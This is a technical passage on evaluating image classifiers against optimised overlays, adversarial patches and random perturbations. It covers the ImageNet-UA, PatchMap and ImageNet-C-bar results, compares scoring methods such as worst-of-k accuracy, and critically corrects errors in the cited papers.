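The same loop can make patches that help a classifier, if the target is the right class. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) optimised one patch per class and pasted it only onto pictures of that class. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised a classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by 26.3%. On pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, the gain averaged 31.7 percentage points, although the loop had used none of these corruptions. In a trial with printed patches on four objects, each seen from 18 camera positions, accuracy on a toy racing car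 rose from 22% to 83%, and the smallest gain for any object was from 67% to 83%. Whoever applies the patch must already know the right class, so the method is for designers who control an object, such as a drone's landing pad. Because a patch may raise accuracy on pictures of its target class, testers also have a reason to remove those pictures before they measure an adversarial patch.

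## Optimising the lines, shapes or words of an overlay

An optimised overlay falls between a random overlay and an adversarial patch. A program can keep the form of an overlay, such as black lines or coloured polygons, and use a model's weights to choose the position of the lines or the colours of the polygons. The picture still looks as if someone had drawn on it, but making the overlay now requires access to a model.

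An overlay of lines, shapes or words usually has fewer numbers for the program to adjust than a 50 by 50 pixel patch, which has 7,500. A straight black line of fixed width has four, the coordinates of its two ends, so a drawing of 12 lines has 48. Having so few numbers to adjust limits the program's ability to mislead the model, but a person can copy the drawing with a marker pen.

### Limiting the parameters instead of the pixels

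Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test of this kind called ImageNet-UA. In the paper's 2023 version, which differs greatly from the first, the test uses eight perturbations from a collection of nineteen, and developers may not train a model on any of the eight. Each perturbation is a function A that takes the clean picture x and a list of adjustable parameters δ:

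$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm is either L2 or L∞. The bound ε limits the parameters here, whereas for invisible changes it limits the difference between the two pictures. The pixels under a polygon can therefore change a lot while δ stays small, and the same ε allows different amounts of visible change in different perturbations.

The program looks for the permitted δ that gives the highest loss, where f is the model and y the right class:

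$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; L(f(A(x, \delta)),\, y)$$

The paper prints "argmin" in this equation, but minimising the usual loss, which is low when the model is right, would help the model classify correctly. Accuracy falls as the program takes more steps, so the program must be raising the loss.

The program uses projected gradient descent. It starts with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, much as it would the pixels of a patch, but here each step raises the loss. If a step breaks the bound, the program moves δ back to the nearest permitted value. Under an L∞ bound of 0.05, for example, it resets a parameter of 0.053 to 0.05. Under an L2 bound, it shrinks all the parameters by the same factor. The eight perturbations take between 80 and 100 steps.

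ImageNet-UA fits new parameters to every picture and accepts any wrong answer, which is an easier task than making a universal patch.

### Rings, striped noise, polygons and shifted bars

Wood lays rings like those in a sawn tree trunk over the picture. The rings come from the function sin √(u² + v²), where u and v are horizontal and vertical coordinates from the centre of the rings. The program optimises the values that go into this function, which bends and shifts the rings.

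Gabor covers the picture with noise made from many small striped blobs that fade towards their edges. An array that is zero almost everywhere determines where the blobs go, and the program optimises the values in it.

Kaleidoscope draws polygons in random colours, then optimises the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the individual pixels along its border.

Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the red, green and blue channels separately within each bar. Coloured fringes appear where the channels no longer line up, as in a damaged video. Glitch adds no new shapes and is closer to LineShift than to an overlay.

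Some of the eleven perturbations outside the main test are optimised versions of familiar overlays. Polkadot places coloured circles at random and optimises their sizes. Mix blends in a photograph of another class and optimises its opacity at each pixel. Prison lays grey bars over the picture and optimises the pixels within them, so it is effectively a bar-shaped patch.

### Accuracy before and after optimisation

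Kaufmann and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50 in several places. The unoptimised versions use random starting parameters.

| Perturbation | Unoptimised | Optimised, main results | Optimised, transfer experiment | Optimised on a small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 55.7% | 6.3% | 30.8% | 57.7% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 0.9% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
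| Glitch | 55.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| Average of all eight | 56.4% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 43.2% |

The model's accuracy on clean pictures was about 75% to 76%. The second and third columns of results should roughly agree, since in both the program optimised the parameters on the ResNet-50 itself. But they differ by up to 30 points, and the paper does not explain why. The transfer experiment may have used weaker settings. In both columns, optimisation lowers accuracy considerably for Wood, Gabor and Glitch.

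Optimising the overlay hardly matters for Kaleidoscope, because polygons with random colours already reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%. In a multiple-choice test, people picked the right class for 93% of the Kaleidoscope pictures, compared with 95% of clean ones. They scored 93% on Gabor and 91% on Wood, but only 80% on Glitch. They also marked 16% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the model's errors on Glitch may come from pictures that are unclear to people too.

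The average over all eight exaggerates how much optimisation adds to the effect of an overlay of the same appearance. Before optimisation, JPEG, Pixel and Snow each lowered the model's accuracy by about one point or less, probably because their random starting parameters change the picture very little. If so, the comparison for Snow, for example, is between hardly any snow and a lot of it.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared their gradient method, which takes at most 100 steps, with a randomised grid search that ran the model 1,000 times per picture. Average accuracy was 74.1% under the search and 7.2% under the gradient method. They do not name the model. It is unlikely to be the ResNet-50 in the table, because that model gets only 56% right with a single random draw, and keeping the most harmful of 1,000 draws should lower accuracy at least as much. It may be an ordinary classifier of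 CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, for which they report a similar figure of 7.4%.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gain transfers to another model. When the program optimised Glitch on a small vision transformer, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 56% to 30%. Wood lost its whole advantage, and the ResNet-50 did slightly better on the optimised rings than on random ones. Kaufmann and colleagues write that transferred attacks consistently outperform unoptimised ones. This is true of the averages but not of Wood, which also transferred poorly between the other models they tried. An attacker without access to the tested model would gain little by optimising the rings.

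### Lines that people can copy by hand

In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised straight black lines that someone could add with a marker pen. They used a drawing routine in which a small movement of a line changes the pixels gradually. Gradient-based optimisation doesn't work with ordinary hard-edged lines, because moving one by a hundredth of a pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero.

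Every 100 steps, the program adds ten random lines to the drawing and calculates how strongly the loss depends on the coordinates of each line, old and new. It keeps the lines with the strongest dependence, and the number it keeps grows by one each time until it reaches a set maximum. This favours lines that would change the loss most if they moved, which are not necessarily the lines that already do the most harm.

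The experiment used YOLOv8n-cls, a small classifier from a family better known for object detection, and 500 ImageNet validation pictures. One line changed the model's answer on 15.2% of pictures, 4 lines on 54.8%, 9 on 81.8% and 12 on 87.8%. These percentages include pictures the model had misclassified at first, so they are not quite attack success rates. About 30 short lines worked only slightly better than about 10 long ones.

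The team did not test the same number of random lines, so its figures do not show how much the optimisation contributes. Swingler's results with a few random lines suggest that the advantage could be modest, but he used another model and a different kind of line. Running YOLOv8n-cls on random lines of the same length and width would show how large it is.

To allow for unsteady hands, Khachaturov and colleagues also made a robust version that applies expectation over transformation to drawing errors. At each step, the program draws four variants of the lines, shifts their ends by up to 2.5% of the picture's size, erases a quarter of the drawn pixels and adds up the losses.

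Four people then copied the lines onto printed pictures, which the team scanned. Printing and scanning alone changed the model's answer on about a third of the unmarked pictures, so the team left these out. It also left out pictures on which the digital lines had not worked. On the remaining pictures, copies of the ordinary lines changed the answer in 46.2% of cases and copies of the robust lines in 77.8%. The copies less often led to the same wrong answer as the digital version (7.7% for ordinary lines and 25.9% for robust lines).

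Drawings with more lines worked less well when reproduced on paper, perhaps because they are harder to copy. Robust drawings with three to seven lines succeeded every time, while those with eight to twelve succeeded in 68.4% of cases. The samples were small, though, as the percentages are consistent with 8 drawings in the first group and 19 in the second.

In a separate trial, four people stuck black tape around a paper cup, following the program's design. The model had classified the cup as a "beer glass" with 87% confidence, but every copy of the design changed the label, usually to "bucket" or "paintbrush". The design kept the tape off the cup, so the errors cannot be due to the cup being hidden. However, the trial used only one cup in one scene, and nobody tested tape at random positions.

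*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) uses thin black curves, each defined by four control points. Once a doodle fools the model, the program tries to shrink the area it covers. Nara and Matsui chose Caltech-101, which has 101 classes, because ImageNet has so many similar classes that causing some error would be too easy. The same concern applies to the results of Khachaturov's team, where changing "cockatoo" to "albatross" counts as a success.

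One curve drawn over a picture fooled a ResNet-50 on 64 of 400 pictures it had classified correctly, and three curves fooled it on 247. For a vision transformer, the numbers were 53 and 171. Twenty people copied the successful doodles, and about 80% of the copies still worked. Doodles made for one model fooled the other at most 27% of the time.

Some optimised overlays suggested rules that work without further optimisation. After seeing that three small circles made the ResNet-50 classify a helicopter as an aeroplane, Nara and Matsui drew three circles on other helicopter pictures and got the same result. They show only a few examples, so it is unclear how often this rule works. If the rule is reliable, someone could use it to draw effective overlays without access to the model.

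Targeted attacks with lines mostly failed. Khachaturov and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited options that straight black lines allow. If the target was "tarantula", for instance, the program might only get the image classified as "barn spider".

### How the number of free directions affects the size needed

A program can't turn one word into another by small steps, so gradients are of little direct use for choosing the wording. But it can keep the words the same and adjust how strongly each one appears. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) did this in *Robustness of classifiers* with copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. With the right strengths, the words changed the classifier's output to "pineapple" while the picture looked the same.

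Their theory explains why such a restricted change can be so small. Let d be the number of values in the picture and m the number of independent directions in which the perturbation may change it. Let r* be the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the label, and r_S* the smallest one that uses only m randomly chosen directions. Then

$$\lVert r_S^* \rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\lVert r^* \rVert_2$$

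The reasoning is simplest when the boundary between two classes is flat. The shortest path to the boundary is then perpendicular to it. A random set of m directions out of d contains, on average, m/d of the squared length of that path. The best permitted direction therefore approaches the boundary at √(m/d) times the full rate, so the perturbation must be √(d/m) times as long. With 1% of the directions, it must be ten times as long.

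In the example with hidden words, d/m was about 228, so the factor is about 15. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would then have about 660 adjustable strengths. The smallest unrestricted perturbation is so faint that one 15 times as large can still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues note that copies of three words are not truly random directions, so the example only suggests that the formula holds approximately in such cases.

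Real networks have curved boundaries, and the proof applies to them only if the curve is very gentle. The radius of its tightest bend must be at least roughly 5d/m times the worst-case distance, which is more than a thousand times that distance in the word example. The team could not measure this radius directly, but they checked the formula on 1,000 samples per network. When perturbations were limited to 1% of the directions, those for two ImageNet networks were on average only 4% larger than predicted.

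The square root applies to L2 distance. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, allowing changes only to randomly chosen pixel values. Under an L∞ limit, the change needed grew in proportion to d/m itself. This limit caps how much each value can change, so halving the number of changeable values halves their total effect. At d/m = 228, each value would have to change 228 times as much as in an unrestricted attack. The success rate dropped sharply only when fewer than about 10% of the values could be changed.

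An attacker may not need gradients to succeed by changing a small share of the values. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites a query-based attack that succeeded on ImageNet more than 98.6% of the time by changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values.

The theory is less reliable for large, visible overlays, because it describes the smallest change that crosses the nearest boundary. In the ImageNet-UA results, changes of at most 4/255 per value reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%, so nearly every picture lies within an L2 distance of about 6 of one that the model misclassifies. Adding the grid to the dog picture moves it a distance of about 100. A change that large may cross several boundaries and pass the sharp corners where two of them meet, where the flatness assumption fails.

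Unlike weighted sums of words, drawings made of opaque lines do not form a fixed set of directions, because moving a line changes different pixels, and the size of the change depends on what the line covers. The directions in a real overlay are also not random, and Godfrey and colleagues point out that specially chosen directions can probably do better than random ones.

### What optimisation adds to the same overlay

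The formula also gives a rough estimate of the advantage over a random draw. An overlay with random strengths for the 660 words would be close to a single random direction, so it would need to be about √d, or 388, times the worst-case size. With the best strengths, it needs to be only 15 times that size. Optimisation thus reduces the necessary size by a factor of √m, or about 26.

With few parameters, there is less to gain and random search is more practical. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes a noise pattern like the one in Gabor, with only four parameters. A thousand draws can cover four parameters fairly well, at five or six values each, but they leave almost all of a 660-parameter space untried. This would explain why the randomised grid search did so much worse than gradients.

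Reducing the overlay size needed to fool a classifier leads to more errors only if the random overlay was too weak to begin with. For the ResNet-50 in the transfer experiment, optimising the Kaleidoscope polygons lowered accuracy only from 6.3% to 4.3%. A small ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, classified 60.7% of pictures correctly under random polygons, and optimisation reduced this to 3.5%. Testing with random polygons alone would make the ConvNeXt look far more robust than the ResNet-50, although an attacker with access to the weights could defeat either.

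To measure the gain from optimisation fairly, the random and optimised overlays must have the same form and strength. Random parameters drawn uniformly between −ε and ε have an average magnitude of ε/2, whereas optimisation tends to push parameters towards −ε or +ε. A better control sets each parameter to −ε or +ε at random. Any further drop in accuracy after optimisation then comes from the choice of parameters rather than from a stronger overlay.

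## Choosing and sampling the parameters

To generate random overlays, a tester needs a range for each parameter, such as line width or opacity, and a rule for picking values within it. The tester must also choose how many overlays to sample for each picture and how to combine the results into one score. These choices can change a model's measured robustness by tens of percentage points and can change which of two models scores higher.

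### Setting the range

If the range is too mild, every model stays close to its accuracy on clean pictures, and if it is too strong, even people can't recognise the pictures. Stimberg and colleagues looked for the strongest usable settings. For each perturbation in their benchmark, they tested a grid of settings on a single model, a large ResNet from the Big Transfer family, and took the setting that gave the lowest accuracy. They then looked at 50 perturbed pictures. If there were more than two in which they could not tell which of the 16 broad groups the object belonged to, they moved to a setting on which the model did better and looked again. Once a setting passed, they defined a range around it for random sampling.

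Checking 50 pictures gives only a rough estimate. If 8% of all pictures made with a setting were unrecognisable, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer of them about 23% of the time. The team also inspected only one setting, but the final range includes others around it, some presumably stronger. The benchmark may therefore contain a higher share of unrecognisable pictures than the limit of 2 in 50 suggests.

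Tuning on one model can also bias comparisons between models. Suppose two models have the same average accuracy over all strip widths, but the first does worst at 12 pixels and the second at 20. A tester who tunes on the first model will choose a range around 12 pixels, where it looks weaker than the second. Tuning on the second model would reverse the result.

Stimberg and colleagues found that vision transformers and ConvNeXt models did better on the benchmark than Big Transfer models, and they suggest that cutting the picture into tiles at the start may help. The choice of tuning model may also have contributed, though its effect is probably small for perturbations that hurt all models at similar settings. Repeating the tuning on a vision transformer would show how large the effect is. A tester can reduce it by tuning on several different kinds of model, or avoid it by plotting accuracy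 over a wide range of strengths, as Swingler did with lines.

### Drawing from the range

Two testers can use the same range for a parameter and still get different average accuracies if they sample it differently. Suppose both cover part of each picture with a grey square whose side is between 10 and 50 pixels, and a model fails exactly when the side is longer than 40 pixels. If the first tester picks the side length uniformly, a quarter of the squares are too large, so accuracy is 75%. If the second picks the area uniformly between 100 and 2,500 square pixels, 37.5% of the squares are too large, so accuracy is 62.5%. Both could truthfully describe their test as "random squares of 10 to 50 pixels".

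In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect for random noise. They tested a ResNet-18 on noisy copies of CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly when clean. At a noise radius of 0.08, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it classified 76% of the copies correctly under uniform noise, 62% under Gaussian noise and 61% under Laplace noise. The strength of a typical draw depends on the distribution as well as the radius, so a test report should name both.

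Worst-case accuracy depends only on the range of parameter values, because a rare failure counts as much as a common one. Widening the range can't raise worst-case accuracy, but it can raise average accuracy, for instance if the tester adds milder settings.

### Average, worst-of-k and worst-case accuracy

Let p_i be the share of all possible draws on which the model misclassifies picture i. (In the softmax formula, the same symbol stood for a confidence.) With N pictures, the average accuracy on one draw per picture is

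$$A_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i)$$

Worst-of-k accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the model is right on all k draws. For independent draws, the probability of this is (1 − p_i) multiplied by itself k times, so

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i)^k$$

Full worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures with p_i = 0.

With only one random draw of the parameters per picture, we cannot distinguish a model that fails on 10% of the draws for every picture from one that always fails on 10% of the pictures and never on the rest.

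| Draws per picture (k) | Fails on 10% of draws for every picture | Always fails on 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90% |

For accidental clutter, which affects each picture once, the two models are equally good. But someone who can upload the same picture repeatedly, with a new overlay each time, would get almost any picture past the first model within 50 attempts, while the second model would still stop nine out of ten.

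Worst-of-k accuracy, A_k, lies between A₁ᵏ and A₁. It equals the lower limit if every picture has the same p_i, and the upper limit if every picture either always or never fails. A tester who knows A₁ and A_k can therefore tell roughly how concentrated the failures are in particular pictures.

Another possible score is the share of pictures on which the failure rate is at most some threshold t:

$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : p_i \le t\}$$

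With t = 5%, the first imaginary model scores 0% and the second 90%. With t = 10%, the first scores 100% and the second still 90%, so a small change in the threshold reverses their order. It is safer to plot Q(t) for all thresholds. The plot also contains the average, because the area above the curve equals the average failure rate:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

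This area is 0.1 for both imaginary models, but it is tall and narrow for the first and low and wide for the second.

### How many draws a picture needs

In practice, a tester has to estimate p_i from a limited number of draws. Even if the model is right on all n of them, it may still fail on others. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a result, one asks which p would produce n correct answers in a row only 5% of the time:

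$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 draws without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 10 it is 26% (the approximation, 3 divided by the number of draws, gives 30%), so ten correct answers on a picture are weak evidence that the model is reliable on it. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 draws per picture without a failure, or 1.5 million model runs for 5,000 pictures.

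A tester can prove that p_i is zero only by trying every setting, not by drawing settings at random. This is possible when the list is short. For example, TextOverlay has only 117 combinations of text and colour for each letter size and position.

Someone who has made n draws per picture can estimate worst-of-k accuracy for any smaller k without running the model again. If the model failed on c_i of the n draws, the chance that k of them picked at random include no failure is

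$$\binom{n-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The average of this number over all pictures is an unbiased estimate of A_k. For a picture with 2 failures in 20 draws and k = 10, the number is 24%. Putting the observed failure rate of 10% into the formula (1 − p_i)ᵏ instead gives 35%. This shortcut overestimates accuracy on average, because underestimating p_i raises the result more than overestimating p_i by the same amount lowers it.

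A static test with one draw per picture, such as the benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues, can estimate A₁ well if it has thousands of pictures. It cannot distinguish the two imaginary models. But every model gets the same draws, so no model can score higher merely by getting easier overlays.

### Random, worst-of-10 and grid search

If there are few enough parameters, a tester can compare random draws with a nearly complete search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotating pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to 24 pixels along each axis. These changes are not overlays, but they have only three parameters (an angle and two distances). The team searched a grid of 31 angles and 5 distances along each axis, or 775 settings, and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly at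 every setting.

The table shows top-1 accuracies for three ResNet-50 models on ImageNet.

| Test | Standard training | Training without random crops | Training with random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 76.0% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| One random draw | 63.4% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 47.8% | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Full grid | 31.4% | 16.5% | 32.9% |

The model trained without random crops is 4 points behind the standard one on one random draw, but 15 points behind on the full grid. The ranking of two models can also change. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network beat an adversarially trained one by 60.9% to 58.3% on a single random draw, but lost to it by 2.8% to 6.0% on the grid.

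The standard ImageNet model's failures are spread unevenly across pictures. If it failed equally often on every picture it classifies correctly when clean, a single-draw accuracy of 63.4% would imply a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 12%. The measured 47.8% is far higher, so the model must fail very rarely on many pictures and often on others. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by counting the grid settings that fooled the model on each picture. Most pictures had only a few such settings, but for a sizeable minority, at least 20% of the settings fooled the model.

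Ten draws are not enough because they can miss the failures when only a few settings of a picture fool the model. If 5% of the settings do, ten draws miss all of them 60% of the time. The standard model classified about 16% of the pictures correctly in all ten draws but got them wrong somewhere on the grid. The grid can also miss failures between its points, though perhaps not many. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly in the experiments that used it.

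Gradients barely helped here. After 200 gradient steps from a random start, the standard model's accuracy was 63.1%, almost the same as after one random draw. The loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns or moves, so a gradient search tends to stop at a low peak near its starting point. Gradients did far better than random search in ImageNet-UA, but most of its perturbations have many more than three parameters.

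### Setting a limit on the failure rate

Zhang and colleagues use the term "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that a model stays right under a random perturbation, which is 1 − p_i in the notation above. They report both its average over pictures and the share of pictures on which it reaches a threshold such as 99%. At 99%, this share corresponds to Q(1%). They argue for these scores on the grounds that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, not eliminate it.

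The following results are for two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the gradient attack searches for the most harmful small change.

| Test | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Average accuracy, noise radius 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Pictures that fail on at most 1% of draws, radius 0.03 | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Average accuracy, noise radius 0.12 | 47.1% | 94.9% |
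| Gradient attack | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The standard model fails on every picture under attack, yet it correctly classifies almost 98% of noisy copies at a radius of 0.03. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and so few of the possible small changes to them are harmful that random noise seldom produces one. The attack result is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles accidental noise, and the noise result is almost useless for predicting how it handles an attacker with gradients.

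The noise scores also depend on which pictures the tester counts. Zhang and colleagues include only those that each model classifies correctly when clean, whereas the attack score includes all of them. They leave out misclassified pictures because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense. Counting those pictures as failures instead would reverse the models' order at a radius of 0.03, with about 85% of all test pictures staying within the 1% limit for the standard model and 82% for the adversarially trained one. At a radius of 0.12, the adversarially trained model would still be far ahead, with an average of about 80% against 45%.

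The experiments use noise, but the scores would work the same way for overlays. The tester would randomly sample positions, sizes, colours and opacities instead of noise, and would have to justify the distribution used. A claim that a watermark causes errors on at most 1% of draws means little unless the draws resemble the watermarks the model will encounter.

### Moving one patch across the picture

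An adversarial patch's pixels are usually fixed by the time of the test, but the tester can still choose its position and size. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied these two parameters with a dataset called PatchMap. They pasted the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, with sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, onto ImageNet validation pictures at positions two pixels apart and recorded a ResNet-50's outputs. They also compared several simple rules for choosing the position.

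These are the success rates of the "plate" patch at 50 by 50 pixels on the ResNet-50, among pictures that the model classifies correctly when clean:

| Position of the patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Best of four preset offsets from the centre | 32% |
| Random | 39% |
| Where it covers most of the object, according to a segmentation model | 46% |
| Best position for each picture | 84% |

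The same patch on the same model can therefore look like a moderate threat or a severe one. The preset positions make the attack look weakest, presumably because the team used one offset for all pictures and all four offsets were weaker than an average position. Picking the best of the four separately for each picture would have given the patch four chances and should have beaten a single random position. A tester who always puts the patch in the same place could also underestimate the risk.

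The segmentation rule needs no access to the classifier. A separate network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object, and the program puts the patch where the sum of these values is highest. This gains 7 points over random placement, about a sixth of what the best position gains. Part of the gain may come from hiding more of the object. Kimhi and colleagues note that much of the object's area is not especially vulnerable, so the rule is only a rough guide.

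The best-position score resembles worst-of-k with a very large k. A 50 by 50 pixel patch fits at about 7,700 of the grid positions, but neighbouring positions give similar pictures, so they are far from independent draws. With so many positions tried, even a 10 by 10 pixel version of the plate patch had a harmful position on 69% of pictures. Some of these errors may occur because the patch covers a small detail, not because of its pattern.

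The ranking of the electric guitar and plate patches on the ResNet-50 reverses between the average and worst case. At random positions, the guitar patch had a success rate of 32%, against 39% for the plate. At the best position for each picture, the guitar's rate was 94%, against 84% for the plate. The guitar patch fools the model on more pictures, but apparently at fewer positions on many of them. An attacker who cannot control where a sticker ends up should therefore prefer the plate, while one who can try every position should prefer the guitar.

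Several errors in PatchMap's description limit what one can conclude from it. It says that a 10 by 10 pixel patch covers barely 2% of the picture, but the correct figure is 0.2%. It also credits the patches to the wrong researchers. The text claims that the segmentation rule gains an average of 8 points over random placement, but no row in the paper's results table shows a gain of more than 7.

The size of the search is also unclear. Testing ten patches in three sizes on 50,000 pictures, at every grid position where the patch fits, would take about 15 billion model runs. The paper gives 110 million in one place and 150 million in another. The stated 1.5 GB file size fits the smaller numbers, since the full set of results would take over 100 GB before compression. The team may have used far fewer pictures or positions than it describes. Position matters either way, but the best-position figures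 could change in a complete search.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports similar evidence for traffic signs. It compares patches placed centrally, at random, and in areas chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that uses a model's gradients to highlight the areas that most influenced its answer. Patches in the highlighted areas had the highest success rates at both 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, and the larger patches generally succeeded more often. Central placement had mixed results, even though a traffic sign often fills the middle of the picture.

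### Using a patch outside the range it was made for

If a test places a patch at positions, angles or sizes that the optimisation loop did not cover, a low success rate may reflect the mismatch instead of the model's robustness.

PatchMap tests patches at some sizes and positions they were not optimised for. Pintor and colleagues optimised them for a single size and a limited range of positions, and about 39% of the positions where a full-size patch fits in the picture lie outside that range. The mismatch is greater for the smaller versions, because shrinking a patch to 10 by 10 pixels blurs away most of its pattern. PatchMap therefore shows how well shrunken patches work, but patches optimised at the smaller sizes might work better.

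Testing a patch over a narrower range than it was optimised for can also understate how effective a patch could be. Kimhi and colleagues pasted the patches without rotation, although the optimisation had covered a range of angles. A patch optimised only for upright use would not be a compromise between angles and could be more effective in this test. To find out how vulnerable a model is over a given range of positions and sizes, a tester should optimise the patch over that same range. A tester who wants to know how much harm an existing sticker does can leave it unchanged and vary only its placement.

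The same caution applies to models trained on the perturbation. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves empty areas at the edges, which Engstrom and colleagues normally filled with black. When they trained with black areas and tested with mirrored parts of the picture, or the other way round, accuracy dropped significantly. Training on a random mixture of the two roughly matched the better result for each. A setting that is rarely listed as a parameter, such as the fill colour, can thus affect the outcome.

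### Choosing which kinds of perturbation to include

A classifier's score depends on which types of perturbation the test includes, much as it depends on the range of a parameter. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined this for ImageNet-C, a popular set of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. They suspected that some training methods do well on ImageNet-C because they change the training images in ways that look similar to its corruptions, even though developers leave out the corruptions themselves.

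To check, they built a second set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "ImageNet-C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and selected the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They measured similarity by comparing the average change that each corruption causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. To keep the overall difficulty constant, they set the strengths so that a model with ordinary training would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old one.

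The table below shows error rates for ResNet-50 models, so lower is better. AutoAugment uses a learned mixture of image edits, AugMix blends several edited copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian adds noise inside random squares. The last column leaves out a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, two of the ten new corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-C̄ without two corruptions |
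|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 57.2% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set Patch Gaussian falls behind even AutoAugment. Without the two corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have almost no advantage over ordinary training. Five other models that do not rely mainly on such training methods showed no consistent increase in errors, so the new set does not seem to be harder in general.

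A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues helps explain why the selection matters so much. They trained networks on a mixture of two corruptions, motion blur and impulse noise, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was close to zero. A few similar training examples are therefore enough to raise a model's score on a corruption, and that score may then be a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Mintun and colleagues recommend choosing training methods on one set of corruptions and testing the result on another, dissimilar set.

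## Scoring a test and checking that it is valid

After sampling the perturbations, a tester has to turn the model's answers into a score. Stimberg and colleagues do this for the three hold-out perturbations of their benchmark in four steps:

1. Keep only the validation pictures that belong to one of the 16 broad groups, and apply each of the three perturbations to every one of them.
2. Run the model on the results, average its confidence over the classes in each group, and take the group with the highest average as the answer.
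3. Count a picture as correct only if the answer is right under all three perturbations.
4. Calculate the share of correct pictures in each group, and average the 16 shares.

### Averaging the confidence within a group

The 16 groups differ greatly in size. Dogs account for 109 of their 207 classes and birds for 49, while airplanes, cleavers and rotisseries have one each. Suppose a model cannot identify a picture and gives all 1,000 classes a confidence of 0.1%. If the program added up the confidences in each group, the answer would be "dog", with 10.9% against 0.1% for "airplane". If it averaged them instead, all 16 groups would tie at 0.1%.

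Averaging can also produce a surprising answer. If a model gives the dog breeds 95% in total and "airliner" 1%, the average for dogs is 95% / 109, or 0.87%, and the program outputs "airplane". The rule is still defensible because ImageNet has about 109 times as many dog images as airliner images. Training on it biases a classifier toward dogs, and dividing by the number of classes removes that bias. This is appropriate if the test treats dogs and airplanes as equally common, as step 4 does. But it relies on the confidences being accurate probabilities, which is doubtful for values as small as 1%.

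*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) also averages the confidences in each group rather than retraining the model's last layer for 16 classes. In ShuffleNet, a small network, that layer contains more than half of the parameters, so retraining it would largely mean testing a different model. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which introduced the 16 groups, adds the confidences instead, so two tests with the same groups can give the same model different scores.

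### Giving every group the same weight

ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so 5,450 of the 10,350 pictures in the test show dogs and only 50 show airliners. Without weighting, a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%, and one that recognised all dogs and birds would score over 76%. Averaging the accuracies of the 16 groups reduces these scores to 6.25% and 12.5%.

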